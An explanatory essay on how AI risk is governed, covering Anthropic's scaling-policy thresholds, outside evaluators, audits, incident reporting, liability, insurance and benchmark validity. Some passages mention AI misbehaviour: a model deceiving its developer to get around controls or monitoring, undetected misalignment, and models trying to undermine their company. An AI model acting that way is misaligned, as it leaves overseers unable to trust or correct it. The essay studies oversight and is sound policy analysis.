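For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, New York's highest fine would be $3 million (0.015% of revenue), while the EU's could reach $600 million (3%). The embarrassment of an American fine probably matters more than the money.

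California requires developers to set thresholds but doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. A company with an ambitious plan may therefore break the law by missing one of its own deadlines, while a company that promised very little complies. This gives both companies a reason to promise less. The state also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that doesn't prevent vague ones.

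### Anthropic's thresholds

Companies wrote such plans before any law required them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and legislators later drew on all of them. Anthropic's policy has been tried the longest, and the company has been fairly open about what went wrong.

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. The policy defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left most of the detail on higher levels for later.

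Some of this worked. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company put the level 3 safeguards into use in May 2025. The policy also made small lapses detectable. In a review of its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out basic elicitation techniques (ways of bringing out a model's full ability) in others. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. The change may have been justified, since rushed tests are less reliable, but it also shows how easily a company can resolve a breach of its own policy by changing the rule.

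The bigger problem was the thresholds, which Anthropic said had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" when it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

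Some invented numbers show how a test can stop being useful. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the quick test 99% of the time. If a share $q$ of harmless models also pass, then after a pass the chance that the model is dangerous is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.2}{0.99 \times 0.2 + q \times 0.8}$$

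When harmless models knew little biology and only 10% of them passed, a pass raised the chance that a model was dangerous from 20% to 71%. Once 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises that chance only from 20% to 21%, so evaluators learn almost nothing from running the same test.

Anthropic tried to get better evidence by supporting a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The threshold for automating AI research was similarly hard to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

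When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, so in that sense the thresholds still worked inside the company. But Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would be a clear signal for other companies and governments to act, and an uncertain result did not persuade them. This is a warning for the EU, whose code requires measurable risk levels of the kind that Anthropic could not measure.

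Besides ambiguity, the company blamed the rewrite on a political climate hostile to regulation and on safeguards at the higher levels that no company could achieve alone. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

### What replaced them

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The capability thresholds remain mainly in the recommendations for the industry, under which a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic separates the two because if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It promises to meet the industry standard only in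 certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

For itself, Anthropic commits to three main things:

- A public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.
- A *Risk Report* every three to six months, which describes what its models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards exist and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
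- Outside review of some of those reports, and a roughly yearly check by a third party on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

The yearly check covers procedure only, not whether the procedures made anyone safer.

For example, one of Anthropic's Roadmap goals was to develop an internal method that found ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared its results with those from programmes that paid outsiders between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. This is a much better target than "reduce misuse" because the comparison could have shown that Anthropic had missed it, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

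The Risk Reports are detailed, but they state their main conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states in its table of contents that unknown severe misalignment (a model having harmful goals that nobody has detected) is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Readers can examine the argument for each claim, which is a real improvement on an assurance alone. But one reader might take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another 80%, so it would be hard to prove either the company or a critic wrong.

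Supporters of the rewrite think an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that the company would abandon under pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, broadly supports this view and cites the added transparency as a benefit. It also raises concerns that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

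Critics can make the stronger complaint that the old policy was supposed to bind Anthropic when it became hard to keep, and the company loosened it before reaching the levels where that would have happened. Anthropic had always said that it might revise the policy, so it didn't strictly break a promise. But a commitment that the company can rewrite is mostly a forecast of its own behaviour. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all the changes loosened it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

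Laws like California's share this weakness. They can hold a company to its published plan, but only until it publishes another one.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic kept one numerical threshold, which soon caused problems. The policy treats a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

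In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

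METR then made an estimate, with far better access than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that progress on Anthropic's index of capabilities since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the example above, that interval corresponds to a yearly increase of between 27-fold and 470-fold. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but was very unsure about that too.

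The confidence interval includes two, so it does not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Putting a number on the threshold made the disagreement much smaller and easier to describe, but did not remove the ambiguity.

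The policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report on a highly capable model leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether its models are highly capable, so by concluding that the speed-up was just under two, it also concluded that it didn't have to let anyone check unless the Trust asked. It let METR check anyway, but another company, or Anthropic in a worse year, might not. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

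### What outside evaluators get to see

Until recently, outside evaluators had much less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators could often only type requests and read the answers.

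With a short deadline, evaluators can run fewer trials, so they can't rule out as low a failure rate. Suppose a long task takes a model eight hours and the evaluators can run 50 copies at once. They can run 750 trials in five days. If they see no failures, the rule of three from earlier lets them say that the failure rate is below about 0.4%. In four weeks they could run 4,200 trials, and seeing no failures would lower that limit to about 0.07%. They would also have time to notice if one of their tests was broken.

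Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, called "black-box" access, evaluators can query the model but not look inside it, and they get very little information about it. At the middle level, they see some of the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it gives to different words, and get substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest, they can examine everything inside the model and train it further, which may bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. More access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, but it takes up the developer's staff time and makes leaks more likely. Other industries have ways of handling both problems.

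The EU code requires "appropriate" access, and accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues think these phrases correspond to their three levels of access. If they are right, a developer could satisfy the code in some cases by letting evaluators type questions for a few days. They suggest reserving the lowest level for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, but the code doesn't state this restriction explicitly.

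Outside assessors' access to AI developers has improved quickly in 2026. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and company equipment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

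Such "embedded" evaluators can observe a model during training instead of first seeing it just before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because those incidents happened much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also check whether a company's monitoring covers all internal use of its models, which tests of the model alone would not show.

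### Audits that the law requires

Evaluations measure what a model can do, whereas auditors check whether a company's claims are accurate and its practices sound. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, written for AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At levels 2 and 3, they see progressively more private information and take less on trust. At level 4, they check continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers now and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

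The levels are useful because they indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, which the phrase "independently audited" alone does not. They don't measure how safe the company is, so a company could fail a level 4 audit.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that large developers do not need a published framework or an audit until January 2028. After that they must hire an independent auditor every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but legislators dropped them.

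*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards. A financial auditor, by contrast, applies accounting rules that the audited company didn't write. An AI company with a weak plan could therefore pass every year. The audit would still catch a company that promised good safeguards but didn't build them, which is probably the more common way for a published plan to mislead people.

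CCIA, a technology trade group, objects that no credible industry of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. CCIA has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is reasonable. Still, the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half from the law's signing to learn the job, and a legal duty to hire them is probably the surest way to get the industry started.

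### Government testers

US federal testing of AI models depends on the developers' consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under these agreements, it can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot demand a model or stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies to cooperate. Government testers can bring classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack, so their findings may be valuable even if the testers have no power to act on them.

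In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". They made voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the terms as "police yourselves". That is fair, since the agreement has no penalties, but critics can still hold the companies to their promise of outside audits.

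The EU's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. If it finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards and, if necessary, have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The Office therefore does not need a developer's consent to evaluate a model, but its staff face the same zone of ambiguity as everyone else, and the power to withdraw dangerous models is hard to use when the best available test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one.

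### Why access is not enough

An evaluator with a desk in the building has access, but the public learns about a problem only if several other things also go right. Very roughly,

$$P(\text{public learns}) = a \times m \times r$$

where $a$ is the chance that the evaluator can see the relevant evidence, $m$ is the chance that the evaluator's methods then reveal the problem, and $r$ is the chance that the evaluator can report it. If the methods catch 40% of problems and the evaluator can report half of what it finds, even perfect access lets the public learn of only 20%.

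METR's work at Anthropic is a good example because the access was excellent. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that they could freely share their overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep competitors from using the information to speed up their own work, which is reasonable and may be good for safety. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe the kind of evidence they covered. But outside scientists can't check the reasoning, so they have to decide whether to trust METR. This is better than having to decide whether to trust Anthropic, but it is a smaller improvement than the phrase "independently assessed" suggests.

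Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has more detailed reporting rules, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements with all four assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of the four, Goodfire, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an inspector.

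The independence of evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to conclude that a leading model is unsafe. METR took no payment for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, but few organisations can afford to work that way.

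The methods may be the hardest part to fix. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from the developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in public. In its work at OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to undermine the company during internal use. A specific claim is much closer to a measurable target than "assess the risk", and readers can see which claims the evaluators could not check.

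Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists them among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. Legislators who accept this proposal would have to decide what the evaluators can see, which claims they test, who pays them and who makes the final decision on redactions. Companies and their evaluators now negotiate these terms themselves, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

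## Relying on evidence gathered after release

Embedded evaluators, like other testers, mostly try to judge harms that have not happened yet. Some people would put more of the effort into dealing with harms after they occur. Companies would report accidents, injured people could sue, insurers would charge careless companies more, and regulators could order a company to fix or withdraw a system that had caused harm. These measures would not require anyone to forecast a system's risk before its release.

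Evidence gathered after release has statistical advantages over laboratory tests. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure, which would be hard to arrange in a laboratory, but a chatbot used a billion times a day reaches that number in three days. Those uses also include each kind of conversation in its real proportion, so nobody has to guess how many are emergencies. However, this approach depends on someone noticing the failures.

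Vaccines show how well monitoring after release can work. US regulators licensed a rotavirus vaccine in 1998, after trials with about 10,000 vaccinated infants. Within a year, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction. Officials suspended the vaccine, and follow-up studies eventually estimated the extra risk at roughly one infant in 10,000, which the trials had been too small to establish. The reports alerted officials to the problem, but researchers also needed to know how many infants had received the vaccine to measure the risk.

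A company can also withdraw a hosted AI system much faster than a manufacturer can recall millions of faulty cars. It cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### What companies must report

The EU AI Act has two main duties of this kind for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, a provider must follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on how its system performs throughout its life. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* adds a duty to report serious incidents, which works like this:

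1. The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of a serious incident. This starts the clock.
2. The provider reports it to the national authority as soon as it finds a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case before the deadline. The first report can be incomplete.
3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the problem. It must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authority.
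4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and immediately notifies the European Commission.

A separate set of deadlines covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists:

| What happened | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
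| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Developers of general-purpose models must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Act's definition of an incident includes harm that an AI system led to only "indirectly". DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this. Some incidents will also be hard to notice. A hospital knows when a patient dies, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system will usually just get an email that doesn't reveal the bias.

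Most of the high-risk regime is not yet working. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are still on hold, so in practice the duty clearly applies to hardly anyone. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk rules that the EU planned to delay. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by late July, almost a year after the legal deadline, and only a few member states had notified it of their contact points.

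The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The exemption for older systems whose design does not change significantly covers monitoring and incident reports too. This is unfortunate, because regulators could learn most from the systems with the longest record of use.

California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026, but only from developers of frontier models and only for four kinds of "critical safety incident":

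- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

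Developers report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The fourth category is the most useful for prevention because it covers a warning sign before anyone gets hurt. But the law would not cover a chatbot that gave 500 people slightly wrong drug doses unless the case fit one of the four categories.

### Ten incidents out of how many?

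Suppose two companies each report ten incidents. If the first company's system had a million uses and the second had a billion, the first system's reported incident rate is a thousand times higher. A regulator who sees only the reports cannot tell the two apart. The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = n \times p \times r$$

where $n$ is the number of uses, $p$ is the probability of an incident per use, and $r$ is the share of incidents that someone reports. The regulator wants to know $p$ but sees only the product. If reports rise from 100 to 150 in a year while use triples, the system has probably become safer, unless people have also become less willing to report.

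Chance adds much less uncertainty than this. With ten incidents, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 5 to 18. A regulator who knew $n$ and received every report could therefore estimate $p$ to within roughly a factor of two, which is enough to distinguish ten in a million from ten in a billion.

Companies know how often people use their systems, so it would be easy to require that figure with every incident report. Neither Article 73 nor the California law requires it. The regulator would have to define a "use", since an agent that works alone for eight hours has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question. It would also need the figure broken down by type of use, because some types are riskier than others. The share of incidents that people report is harder to find out, and regulators would probably have to check a random sample of uses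 themselves to estimate it.

### What happened with medical devices

Medical devices are the best available test of this approach, because the FDA has authorised hundreds that use AI and has required incident reports for decades. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 943 reports that the FDA received about such devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. Without figures on use, nobody can tell whether these products are more dangerous than the others, have more users, or have manufacturers that report problems more conscientiously.

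The reports were often too incomplete to help. None of them gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Some of the information they did contain was misleading. The FDA's database listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but one was unrelated to the device, according to the report's text, and the other report gave no indication that the device was involved. Meanwhile, a heart monitoring platform had only two reports, both about its failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

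Even a complete report may not reveal whether the AI caused the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 25% possibly involved the AI, while 35% contained too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events, in which 82% involved problems with getting the right data into the system and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. To protect patients, a regulator should want to hear about both kinds of problem, but they need different remedies.

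Some failures cannot be detected from an individual report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's outcome can prove it, because one patient in five should be healthy even if the device works perfectly. To detect the error, someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.

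Reports still contain some information. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 903 AI devices with two databases, one of US incident reports and one of European safety notices. Their figures can be rearranged as a sorting rule:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one database | 77 | 21 (27%) |
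| In neither database | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device in one of the databases was thus about ten times as likely to have been recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices were in none of them. Ren and colleagues counted every report up to the end of the study period, including any that arrived after a recall, so some of the other 21 may have been reported only after their recall. Recalls are also only a rough guide to danger, since companies recall devices for trivial faults and sometimes fail to recall dangerous ones.

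The same study suggests that evidence from before release still matters. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one, though the gap was much smaller and very uncertain after adjusting for other differences between devices. In a separate study reported by MedTech Dive, about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that manufacturers could have found some of the problems earlier.

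Babic and colleagues recommend that manufacturers report every quarter on how a device performs in different groups of patients, and on any changes to its training data or to how people use it. These reports would fix several of these problems, but they are closer to continuous testing than to waiting for complaints.

### Making companies pay for harm

Under liability law, a person injured by a product can make the responsible company pay. This is attractive because the court does not need to know the risk in advance. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its own system than a regulator does. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) argued that companies' greater knowledge favours liability, but that liability works badly when companies are unlikely to be sued or cannot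 afford to pay.

Both problems arise with AI. In most civil cases, the victim has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose doctors miss 20 of every 1,000 tumours, and doctors who rely on a new AI system miss 25. The system caused five extra misses, but nobody knows which five. Each of the 25 patients can show only a 20% chance that the system caused the miss, so all of them could lose. On this kind of evidence, the system would have to more than double the error rate for any of them to win.

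Legislators can make proof easier. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, including AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage, as long as the victim shows this is likely. But the rules do not cover discrimination, so they will not help the rejected job applicant.

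US courts are working out the same questions case by case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement may compensate a family and frighten other companies, but it ends the case without a ruling on what caused the harm, so regulators learn less from it than from a verdict.

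Very large harms are a different problem because a developer can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so preventing the catastrophe would be worth up to that much to society. But the developer's own expected loss is $10 million a year, so prevention would be worth only that much to the developer. A bankrupt company also cannot compensate anyone, and a court award is not much use after a sufficiently bad disaster.

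The best reply to this is law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that courts award extra damages when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. This would improve incentives if near misses usually come before catastrophes. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was and how bad it would have been, which is the measurement that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

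### What insurers will cover

Insurance could solve part of the problem of developers being unable to pay for the harm they cause. If the law required developers to carry enough cover, victims would get paid even if a developer went bankrupt, and insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge the dangerous ones more. For this to work, insurers must be able to estimate how often claims will arrive, how large they will be, and how many could arrive at once.

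The last of these is especially awkward for AI. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each of which has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI failure. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, expected claims are the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion once a century on average and nothing in other years. An executive at the insurance broker Aon similarly told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 losses at once.

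Several insurers have tried to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion, which would apply to almost any use of AI, for some other kinds of liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

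Others have started selling AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

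Insurers may still be able to price AI risk despite the exclusions. They also removed data breaches from standard policies in the 2010s, then built a separate market for cyber insurance that now collects around $15 billion a year. But the new AI policies are narrow. Armilla can price a fall in accuracy because it has measured the accuracy beforehand and the policy limits what it can lose. Insurers are therefore using tests before release rather than replacing them.

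The leading developers' insurance looks small compared with what they could owe. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. A legislature could require far more cover, but if private insurers refused to sell it, the government would have to provide it or accept that developers could not operate.

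### Governments that test what they buy

A government that uses AI can measure its own systems while they are in use, without waiting for evidence from accidents, lawsuits or insurers. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US federal agencies already have the legal authority to do this, mostly under laws that Congress wrote without AI in mind.

They begin with a law school that nearly signed a contract for an AI product with a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency would have had more protection, because White House guidance requires agencies to monitor the AI they use in high-stakes settings and to make sure that contracts let them do so. Ho and colleagues combine this guidance with older laws to get three levels of evaluation:

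- For every AI project, agencies would set goals, measure results against a baseline and report them each year. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 already requires this for agencies' programmes in general.
- For systems that need closer attention, procurement rules let an agency set performance standards, test a product before fully committing to it, and make the vendor keep evidence that it still meets the standards.
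- For high-stakes systems, agencies would run pilots or randomised trials, using the evaluation plans that the Evidence Act of 2018 requires.

Only the trials have a control group, so only they can show whether a system caused an improvement. Ho and Martin helped run one in Colorado on a generative AI tool that helps officials establish the facts in unemployment benefit claims. The main hope was that the tool would save officials time. They liked it, but the trial did not find that it saved them time. An agency that had only asked its staff what they thought might have bought the tool for the wrong reason.

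Agencies are also well placed to supply the missing denominator. A benefits office knows how many claims it handled, and it can carefully recheck a random sample of them, including claims nobody complained about. This would let it estimate its error rate, which it cannot do from complaints alone.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that little of this happens. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, such as facial recognition and traveller screening, but its evaluation plan for 2025 does not mention AI. Agencies that choose their own targets also tend to choose ones they can meet. The department reported that its system for spotting dangerous travellers and cargo had beaten all its targets, which included the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers stopped from boarding. None measured how often the system flagged innocent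 people.

Funding is the other limit. Congress passed the Evidence Act without the dedicated funding that its advisers had recommended, and the Treasury, with over 100,000 staff, has fewer than five full-time evaluators. The central government unit that had run more than 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015 no longer exists. The most specific AI requirements come from White House memos, which the next president can withdraw.

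These laws cover only what the federal government does and buys. Ho and colleagues advise private buyers to refuse contracts that forbid testing, but a hospital or bank that wants a product badly enough can still sign one.

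## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

A buyer who has signed away the right to test a product must rely on the developer's pre-release tests. How well those tests predict a system's behaviour in use is the first factual question on which the five views differ.

People who want a numerical limit expect tests to predict failure rates well if testers sample inputs in the proportions found in real use. People who think nobody can certify a learned system expect test results not to hold for new inputs, because no causal theory connects the tested cases to the rest. Supporters of proxies expect test scores to be too unstable for sorting thousands of products. Those who would regulate a developer's own risk management expect tests to work best when run by insiders, who know the product and can adapt a test to it. People who rely on evidence after release expect that nobody will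 foresee the most important failures.

The evaluation gap between tests and real use has several causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### What benchmarks measure

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity in a second 2025 paper, *Measuring What Matters*. They searched more than 46,000 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them.

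About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in tests of alignment, which often target ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence of their validity.

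For a regulator, the most important finding on sampling is that only 7% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling. The $3/n$ rule assumes a random sample, so a clean score on the other benchmarks does not give a valid upper limit on the failure rate. Even the 7% sampled from tasks that researchers had defined, which may not resemble what users do. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

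The review covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and developers' private tests may be better. Pairs of reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. The review shows that many designers never offered evidence that benchmark scores predict behaviour in use, but it does not show that the scores fail to predict it.

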